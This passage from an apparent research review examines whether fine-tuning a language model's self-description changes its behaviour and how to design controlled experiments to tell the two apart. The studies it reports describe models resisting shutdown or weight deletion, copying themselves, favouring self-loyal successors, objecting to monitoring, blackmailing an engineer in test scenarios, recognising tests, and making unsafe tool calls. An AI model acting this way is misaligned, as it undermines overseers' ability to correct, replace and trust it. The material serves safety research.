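The reactions in that study expressed attitudes, such as an expectation of failure. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tried to remove attitudes from the training data. They trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" means when a language model uses it. Different versions learned that "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences.

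Each version was trained on 1,200 questions and answers about its identity. The answers covered what counts as the same self, which changes it survives and when it ends. For instance, the weights version learned that it ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere. Another model reviewed every answer to exclude any wish, intention, value judgment or claim to be conscious.

The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of the five things and keep the others, for example by replacing the weights and deleting every old copy. The scenario ruled out any effect on the quality of the work, and the model had to approve or decline the proposal. In a second test, a new deployment could keep only three of the five things, and the model ranked them. In a third, the model read about a separate deployment identical to its own and answered whether that deployment was itself. The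 first two columns of numbers show the change from the original models in percentage points.

| What "I" refers to | Declines to end it | Ranks it first to keep | Calls an identical copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | 70% |
| Running process | +52 | +45 | 0% |
| Model family | +27 | +55 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | 83% |

The original models called the copy themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Training on one identity mostly made the models more willing to give up the other four things, which they protected less often in 14 of 20 comparisons. This helps rule out a general rise in self-protection or a general effect of fine-tuning on 1,200 strange dialogues. The versions trained on other identities served as controls for one another.

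### How much of this is logic?

Some of these answers hardly count as generalization. The weights version learned in training that anything with the same weights is the same self, so if it says that an identical copy is itself, it is applying that definition. The running-process version's zero follows in the same way, because that version learned that a second process is a different individual.

A model that says "I end when the weights are gone" has a reason to decline to end them only if it also treats its own ending as something to avoid. The training data didn't supply that premise, so the models must have had it already. Earlier training seems a likely source, because the original models approved a plan to shut them down and give their work to another system only about half the time. Hao and Ho's training seems to have redirected this existing reluctance toward the loss of the weights.

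The weights version applied its definition consistently. It approved a shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical copy would take over, and in 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. A model that had only become more stubborn would have declined in both cases.

The definitions imply nothing about whether more copies would be better. The four versions whose selves can exist in several places approved making a copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of answers, up from 15% in the original models, even though the copy had no use. Hao and Ho regard this as their most consequential result for safety. But the same versions also became 16 to 29 points more willing to copy an unrelated model, which leaves a rise of only 5 to 12 points specific to copying themselves. Each rate is based on about 160 answers, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

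A test about successors gives clearer evidence of a step beyond the definitions. The models were asked how to set up a more capable replacement. In 96% of answers, the original models chose one that would follow the human operator. The versions that identified with a family, a goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46% of answers, and in most of the rest they chose to train the successor as their own continuation. However, this was one of three options they were given, and a model may choose an option it would never have proposed.

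All of these tests asked models to make choices in hypothetical scenarios, and none of the choices were carried out. One of the five original models refused to answer most of the questions. It gave a usable decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts, so its baseline is uncertain. The researchers trained each version only once and have not tested whether the effects survive further training.

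James Chua and colleagues trained models to make a different claim about themselves, that they are conscious. According to Hao and Ho, models trained only to make this claim also expressed related preferences about being shut down, having their weights deleted, keeping memories, being monitored and having autonomy. Being conscious doesn't logically require objecting to monitoring, so these preferences go further beyond the trained statement than a refusal to delete one's own weights. They may come from stories, where conscious machines often resent being watched. But an expressed preference is still partly a self-description, and a model that says it dislikes monitoring may do nothing to avoid it.

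These experiments suggest a rough rule for personality traits: a trained self-description should change a choice most when the description makes clear which option to take. "I am a considerate person" nearly determines whether to insult a customer. It gives very little guidance on whether to offer $7,500 or $8,000 for a car, so training that self-description might not change the offer, or might change it in a direction that is hard to predict.

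### What developers have found

Companies that build chatbots rely on this kind of spread when they train a model on a description of its intended character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In their tests, a model works on its own in a fictional organization and can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

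The researchers first trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though the assistant in it only advised users facing ethical dilemmas and never faced one itself.

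The test closest to training a self-description used documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on many generated documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories of AI systems that acted well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later training with rewards.

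The stories showed characters acting well and narrated their reasoning, so the training covered conduct as well as self-description. Experimental models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorized the text. But the models had also trained on different amounts of it, and more training could have improved both recall and behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that a model can learn a description without applying it to itself. After the document training, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Similarly, a developer who trains a chatbot on text saying that "Ava is patient" may get a model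 that describes Ava accurately but is patient mainly when the prompt calls it Ava.

Lindsey, who studies Claude's internal workings at the same company, gives a less hopeful account. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the best results from many attempts, and their first attempt had the narrow effect that Lindsey describes. They also found that training on situations close to the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but not in a separate, broader audit. Their successes came from data that explained reasons or described a whole character in many settings. Short friendly replies do neither, so Lindsey's account probably better predicts what trait fine-tuning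 on them will do.

### From choices to self-description

Training only behavior can change self-description. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The training examples contained only choices, but the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked afterward about their attitude to such decisions. Unlike the BIG5-CHAT models, they had no trait label in their prompts to repeat.

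The result doesn't necessarily mean that the models inspected themselves, because training on thousands of gambles might simply make everything connected with risk more probable, including the word "risky" when a model describes itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this simpler explanation in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They repeated three of the experiments with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which changes a single matrix in one layer by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, that means training 20,000 numbers instead of 64 million.

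Besides training models to make risky choices, the researchers trained one model to write insecure code and others to play a game in which they steer the user into saying a secret word, "ring" or "spring," without saying it themselves. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or had the model pick its secret word from a list. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

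| Trained behavior | Smallest adapter, one layer | Full-size adapter, all layers | One vector, no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The last column comes from steering the original model with one fixed vector, which made it describe itself almost exactly as the fine-tuned model did. If a constant push toward risk is enough to make a model both gamble and call itself a gambler, the model need not have observed its own gambling to describe itself that way. The figures for the smallest adapter come from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated.

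The vectors were also specific to each behavior. Those for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The risk vector produced correct self-descriptions on the code questions only about 20% of the time, and the code vector did so on the risk questions about 10% of the time. Training therefore didn't give the models a general ability to report on themselves. A model tuned on friendly replies might learn to call itself friendly but still be unable to say whether it gives in early when bargaining.

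*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the risk experiment as a case of models using privileged access to their own workings. It also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that the simpler explanation fits less well. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes of the options. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. If a model learned to weigh an apartment's price three times as heavily as its size, making words about price more probable wouldn't lead it to report that ratio. Some self-descriptions may therefore contain information about what the training did, at least when the trained rule is simple and applies to every example.

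When a model's misbehavior is trained away, its self-description can change back too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to cause broad misbehavior, then on data known to reverse it. The misbehaving models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original or repaired models did. This counts against the idea that models always flatter themselves.

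These results are compatible with the weak, generic self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found, because a model may correctly report which way training pushed it without being able to predict in which situations it behaves worse. Trait fine-tuning is a harder case than risky choices because, although it pushes consistently in one direction, "agreeable" covers many behaviors that are absent from the training examples.

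### When behavioral training distorts the questionnaire

Training on behavior can also change questionnaire answers without changing the personality they describe. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared the original GPT-4o with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code. Each model answered the BFI as 100 assigned characters, ten times per item.

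The original model gave an extreme answer (1 or 5) in 29.8% of its responses. That share was 27.1% after training on secure code and 60.4% after training on insecure code, though neither kind of code has anything to do with personality. On a questionnaire about moral values, extreme answers rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. They also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the increase.

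The answers also became less repeatable. On the moral questionnaire, Costa and Vicente counted how often the same character's answers to the same item differed by at least 4 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This happened in none of 3,000 combinations of character and item for the original GPT-4o, in 2 after training on secure code, and in 109 after training on insecure code. The model trained on insecure code still perfectly followed a simple instruction to look up numbers in a table, so it hadn't lost the ability to give a rating. Costa and Vicente suggest that the training damaged the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

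The rise in extreme answers shows one way a trait score can mislead, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o described itself differently, because the models were playing assigned characters. Suppose a model answers 4 to the ordinary agreeableness items and 2 to the reversed ones, for a score of 4. If training only pushes every answer to the nearer end of the scale, the answers become 5 and 1 and the score rises to 5. A developer would see a large gain in agreeableness, and reverse scoring would not expose the error. One warning sign would be the other four traits also moving further from the middle, each in the direction it already leaned.

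### What remains of the contrast?

Training now looks unlikely, in general, to change only a model's behavior or only its self-description, because both come from the same weights and a small change can affect both. Wu and colleagues estimated a single direction in a model's internal activity using only questions about first thoughts. Adding it to the untrained model reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift on the other parts of the questionnaire.

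Self-description is also not always the output that changes most or most precisely. When Wu and colleagues gave two of their models standard rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities, scores rose or fell with the general tone of the training. The scale that matched the trained belief moved most for only one of the three pairs of beliefs in Qwen and for none in Llama. But in every set of models, "I don't know" answers rose most after training on being incapable. A developer who used only the rating scales would have seen a generally gloomier model and missed the specific change in what it would answer.

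But the gap between self-report and behavior remains. In that study, 15 of the 17 behaviors either did not change as predicted or did so less consistently or less specifically, and pushback changed the answers of one model but not the other two. It therefore seems more useful to ask which behaviors change when a self-description is trained than whether any do.

The consistency of the training data probably matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies expressing one belief with replies expressing other beliefs, the trained belief spread less specifically than when they used neutral replies. This may help explain why the student essays that Rajput and colleagues used had so little effect. Each writer had a mix of five traits, and a model trained on all the essays was exposed to both high and low levels of every trait. A developer who trains for agreeableness alone has a better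 chance of a coherent result.

A coherent character can still behave in ways that its description doesn't suggest. For example, a company might train its chatbot to sound capable. If the chatbot resembled the capable models in the division task, it might also settle for worse terms on a customer's car, and the company couldn't tell this from the chatbot's answers about its own competence.

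## How can an experiment separate changed behavior from changed answers?

A developer can separate changed behavior from changed answers by training several copies of one model in different ways, then giving every copy the same questionnaire and the same tasks. Suppose the developer wants to know whether training for agreeableness makes a model more generous or only makes it call itself kind. Comparing one tuned copy with the original isn't enough, because the tuned copy's answers and choices can both change for reasons unrelated to agreeableness. The experiment therefore needs controls, each of which rules out a particular wrong conclusion.

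### Which copies to make

The developer trains the agreeable copy on friendly replies to everyday messages, and no training or test prompt names the trait. If the test prompt included a label such as "agreeableness - high", as in BIG5-CHAT, the developer could mistake the label's effect for an effect of the training.

A neutral copy trains on the same messages, with replies that are equally long but neither friendly nor unfriendly. Without it, the developer could mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of agreeableness. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) also trained copies of two small models on medical advice that ranged from entirely correct to entirely harmful. A developer could likewise make a quarter, half or all of the replies friendly. If generosity rises steadily with the share of friendly replies, the rise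 is unlikely to be an accident of training.

Researchers can train a disagreeable copy of the model on rude replies to the same messages used for the agreeable copy. If both copies give away more money than the neutral one, the cause is probably something they share, such as emotional language. A developer who had trained only the agreeable copy would have attributed the extra giving to kindness.

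The prompted copy is the original model with an instruction to be agreeable. Comparing it with the tuned model shows whether training achieved more than a one-sentence instruction could. The comparison can also help explain why training failed. If the prompted copy gives away twice as much as the tuned one, the model is able to act generously, but training on friendly replies didn't bring out that ability.

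The developer should also train each kind of copy several times with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples. Otherwise, a lucky training run can look like an effect of the trait. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent weeks improving the training data. When they repeated one training run with only the seed changed, three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had attributed to the data. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

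The seed can affect a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that one small model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety*, 2025). Some other effects vary much less. The model learned to reason in Greek in all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, and when Wu and colleagues trained self-beliefs with three seeds in four models, the average shifts stayed between 18 and 23 points. Three seeds are therefore a sensible start, since they show roughly how many more the experiment needs.

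### How to test them

Every questionnaire item and every task should begin in a new conversation. Otherwise, the questionnaire may influence how the model does the task, and the developer may mistake that influence for evidence that the questionnaire predicts behavior.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models, adding the same signal when a model answered questionnaires about risk and, separately, when it played two games of chance. Signals built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the play in none of 40. Signals built from the model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests but barely affected its self-description. An effect counted only if it was well outside the range produced by random signals, the equivalent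 of a neutral-data control.

The tasks should also look different from the training data. A model trained on friendly replies that then writes friendly replies may have learned a writing style rather than a general disposition. In the steering study, signals built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, although both games involved risking a gain to get a larger one.

Even when a model's behavior changes in the right task, the cause can be trivial. Signals built from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" seemed to affect both self-reports and play, but only 32% of the effect on play remained after the researchers removed cues such as a preference for larger quantities. A tuned model could seem generous because it tends to name larger numbers. Researchers could detect this if, in half of the games, they asked the model how much it wants to give,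 and in the other half, how much it wants to keep.

Free text needs a judge, unlike dollar amounts. If the only judges are other models, the developer may wrongly conclude that customers will find the chatbot kinder. In *Measure what Matters*, two model judges rated 55 invented police officers and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but one of them agreed much less with human raters (0.55). Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, but this works only if the change doesn't affect what the judge is biased about. For example, a judge that overrates polite phrases will inflate the agreeable copy's rating but not the original's.

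### Traits that should not move

If the agreeable copy also becomes more organized, more outgoing and calmer, the training may have produced a generally pleasant character or a habit of giving flattering answers. The developer would be wrong to call this a change in agreeableness. To check for it, the developer needs to measure at least one other trait, and to measure both traits in more than one way.

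Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) gave psychologists a standard way to make this check. They pointed out that every score reflects both a trait and a method. Two questionnaires can agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" on everything. Campbell and Fiske's matrix lists the correlations between all the measures, so researchers can see whether the trait or the method explains the agreement.

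The table shows the matrix for agreeableness (A) and conscientiousness (C), each measured by a questionnaire, a task and human observers. The agreeableness task could be dividing money, and the conscientiousness task could be working through a long checklist without skipping steps.

| | Questionnaire A | Questionnaire C | Task A | Task C | Observers A | Observers C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
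| Questionnaire A | Reliability | | | | | |
| Questionnaire C | Low | Reliability | | | | |
| Task A | **High** | Lowest | Reliability | | | |
| Task C | Lowest | **High** | Low | Reliability | | |
| Observers A | **High** | Lowest | **High** | Lowest | Reliability | |
| Observers C | Lowest | **High** | Lowest | **High** | Low | Reliability |

The cells marked "reliability" show how well a measure agrees with itself when the researcher repeats it, and they should be the highest of all. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the rest:

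1. Different methods should agree about the same trait, so the "high" cells should be clearly above zero.
2. Each "high" cell should exceed the "lowest" cells in its row and column, which share neither trait nor method.
3. Each should also exceed the "low" cells, where one method measures two different traits.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

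In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, the correlation is 0.57 for one trait measured by two methods, 0.51 for two traits measured by one method, and 0.22 for two traits measured by two different methods. Real measures often did worse. When officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, only one of the 11 qualities met the second requirement.

Filling in the matrix takes many copies, because each tuned model gives only one score on each measure. The developer could train agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, careless and neutral copies with eight seeds each, or 40 in total. This makes the trained levels of agreeableness and conscientiousness uncorrelated. If the two questionnaire scores still rise and fall together, the training has either spread from one trait to the other or changed how the copies answer questionnaires. If the two task scores don't rise and fall together,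 the second explanation is more likely.

Researchers have used the matrix on language models, but not always with different methods. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two self-report questionnaires, so a bias common to questionnaires would make them agree. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* used three methods to measure six narrow traits in simulated people. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, 79% the second and 71% the third, and 68% met all three. Respectfulness, which is part of agreeableness, passed every time, while imagination and curiosity often failed. That study assigned personalities through prompts, so a tuned model would probably do worse.

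The matrix also has statistical weaknesses. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that the original rules include no formal tests and that the correlations mix real disagreement with measurement error, so a noisy task can make a good questionnaire look invalid. They estimate the correlations with the error removed and then test each requirement, but their demonstration uses 18,047 students. With 40 copies, the developer can do little more than repeat each task often enough to make its score reliable.

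### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. People's agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the amount they give away from $100 in a dictator game has a standard deviation of $20. The developer trains eight copies of each kind, and every copy plays 100 games.

| Model | Agreeableness score | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | $30 |
| Neutral copies | 3.0 | $34 |
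| Agreeable copies | 4.6 | $36 |
| Disagreeable copies | 1.4 | $32 |

The agreeable copies score 1.6 points higher than the original, or 2.3 human standard deviations. They give $6 more, or 0.3 standard deviations. But the neutral copies also give $4 more than the original, so the trait accounts for only $2, or 0.1 standard deviations.

Comparing 2.3 with 0.1 directly would be unfair, because even people who differ greatly in agreeableness give similar amounts. With the human slope of 0.20, a shift of 2.3 standard deviations in agreeableness predicts a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations in giving, or $9. The copies shifted by about a fifth of that, or $2. Using 0.16, the correlation for agreeableness in human dictator games, lowers the prediction to about $7, which is still well above the copies' shift.

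The developer also has to decide whether to treat games or trained copies as the independent observations. Suppose single gifts have a standard deviation of $9, and the average gifts of copies trained in the same way have a standard deviation of $3. If the developer treats all 800 games of each kind as independent, the 95% interval for the $2 difference runs from $1.10 to $2.90, and the trait seems to have a definite effect. But games played by the same copy aren't independent, because they all reflect the same training run. Comparing the averages of the eight copies of each kind gives an interval from about −$1.20 to $5.20, which includes zero but excludes the $7 and $9 predicted from the human figures. Detecting a real $2 effect reliably would take about 35 copies of each kind.

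The disagreeable copies give $4 less than the agreeable ones, with an interval from about $0.80 to $7.20, so the direction of the training seems to matter. However, the two groups' scores are 4.6 standard deviations apart, and the human slope predicts an $18 difference for a gap that large.

The developer may conclude that the training greatly changed how the model describes itself, and that the model's generosity changed in the same direction but much less than generosity differs between people with those scores. Most of the $6 rise came from fine-tuning in general. The result doesn't show that the training left other behavior unchanged, since the experiment tested only one game.

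A correlation matrix alone would have made the training's effect on behavior look larger. Across the 24 tuned copies, the agreeableness score and the gifts would correlate at about 0.48, more than twice the human figure, because training pushed the scores to extremes. A correlation shows whether two measures move together but not by how much, so the developer also needs the dollar amounts.

### What counts as one observation

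What to sample depends on the claim. A developer can describe one finished chatbot by sampling many of its replies. Showing what a kind of training does requires several training runs, and generalizing to language models as a whole requires several original models.

Answers to repeated questions, like results from repeated games, are not independent. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions and counted the 180 prompts as 30 independent units. Contreras likewise weighted the repeated answers so that each model counted once. Kaplan also recommends comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so a smaller difference between the original and a tuned copy is not evidence that tuning changed the model.

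### Tests that models recognize

Because the dictator game is famous, a model may recognize it and give the answer it has read about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior, that the change differs between models, and that a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

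If the original and the tuned copy recognize a test equally often, the effect of recognizing it may largely cancel out. However, training could change how often the model recognizes tests, especially if it teaches the model to talk like an ordinary person. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others, but couldn't rule out that test recognition had an influence. The developer could hide the game inside ordinary work, for example by having the model divide a bonus between itself and another agent at the end of a long errand.

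Reasoning before answering can also hide a change. Kaplan's reasoning model gave nearly the same answers after training on data that was three-quarters harmful as after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily with the share of harmful data. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on could wrongly conclude that the training had done nothing.

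### Text in place of action

A model that says "I'll give $36" may not actually send the money. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests in plain chat, then similar requests with software tools available, such as one for wire transfers. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the second version. That version also named the tools, and this change in wording may explain part of the gap. In a starker case from *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2 blacked out private data in its written reply while sending the same data through a tool.

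In people, the trait is linked to choices in much the same way whether the money is real or imaginary, but that may not hold for models. A better test would give each copy of the model an account balance and a payment tool, and record what it transfers. The other player should also be able to respond, because a single reply can't show whether the model stays generous after someone takes advantage of it.

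### The cost of measuring behavior first

Some researchers build a profile mostly from behavior instead of a questionnaire. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, scored 10 small models on how much they vary with context, how readily they comply, how much attention they give to relationships and how well they hold up under stress. In the compliance test, a user objects to the model's opinion over five turns, starting politely and ending by questioning its competence. The full set takes about 193 runs per model, whereas Jeong notes that a 50-item questionnaire can take one run.

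The extra runs showed differences that a single score would hide. Among nine instruction-tuned models, following formatting rules was unrelated to giving in on opinions (0.002). In the four models with data on both, attention to users' feelings was also unrelated to cooperation in a trust game (−0.117), though four models are far too few to settle this.

Scores on a behavioral battery can still depend on wording. Jeong's scripts score attention to relationships by counting words such as "care" and "appreciate" and phrases such as "hope this helps". A copy that had only learned warmer phrases would score higher even if its decisions stayed the same. Running the whole battery on 40 copies would also take about 7,700 runs. For agreeableness, a developer could avoid most of these runs by using only the test in which the user pushes back.
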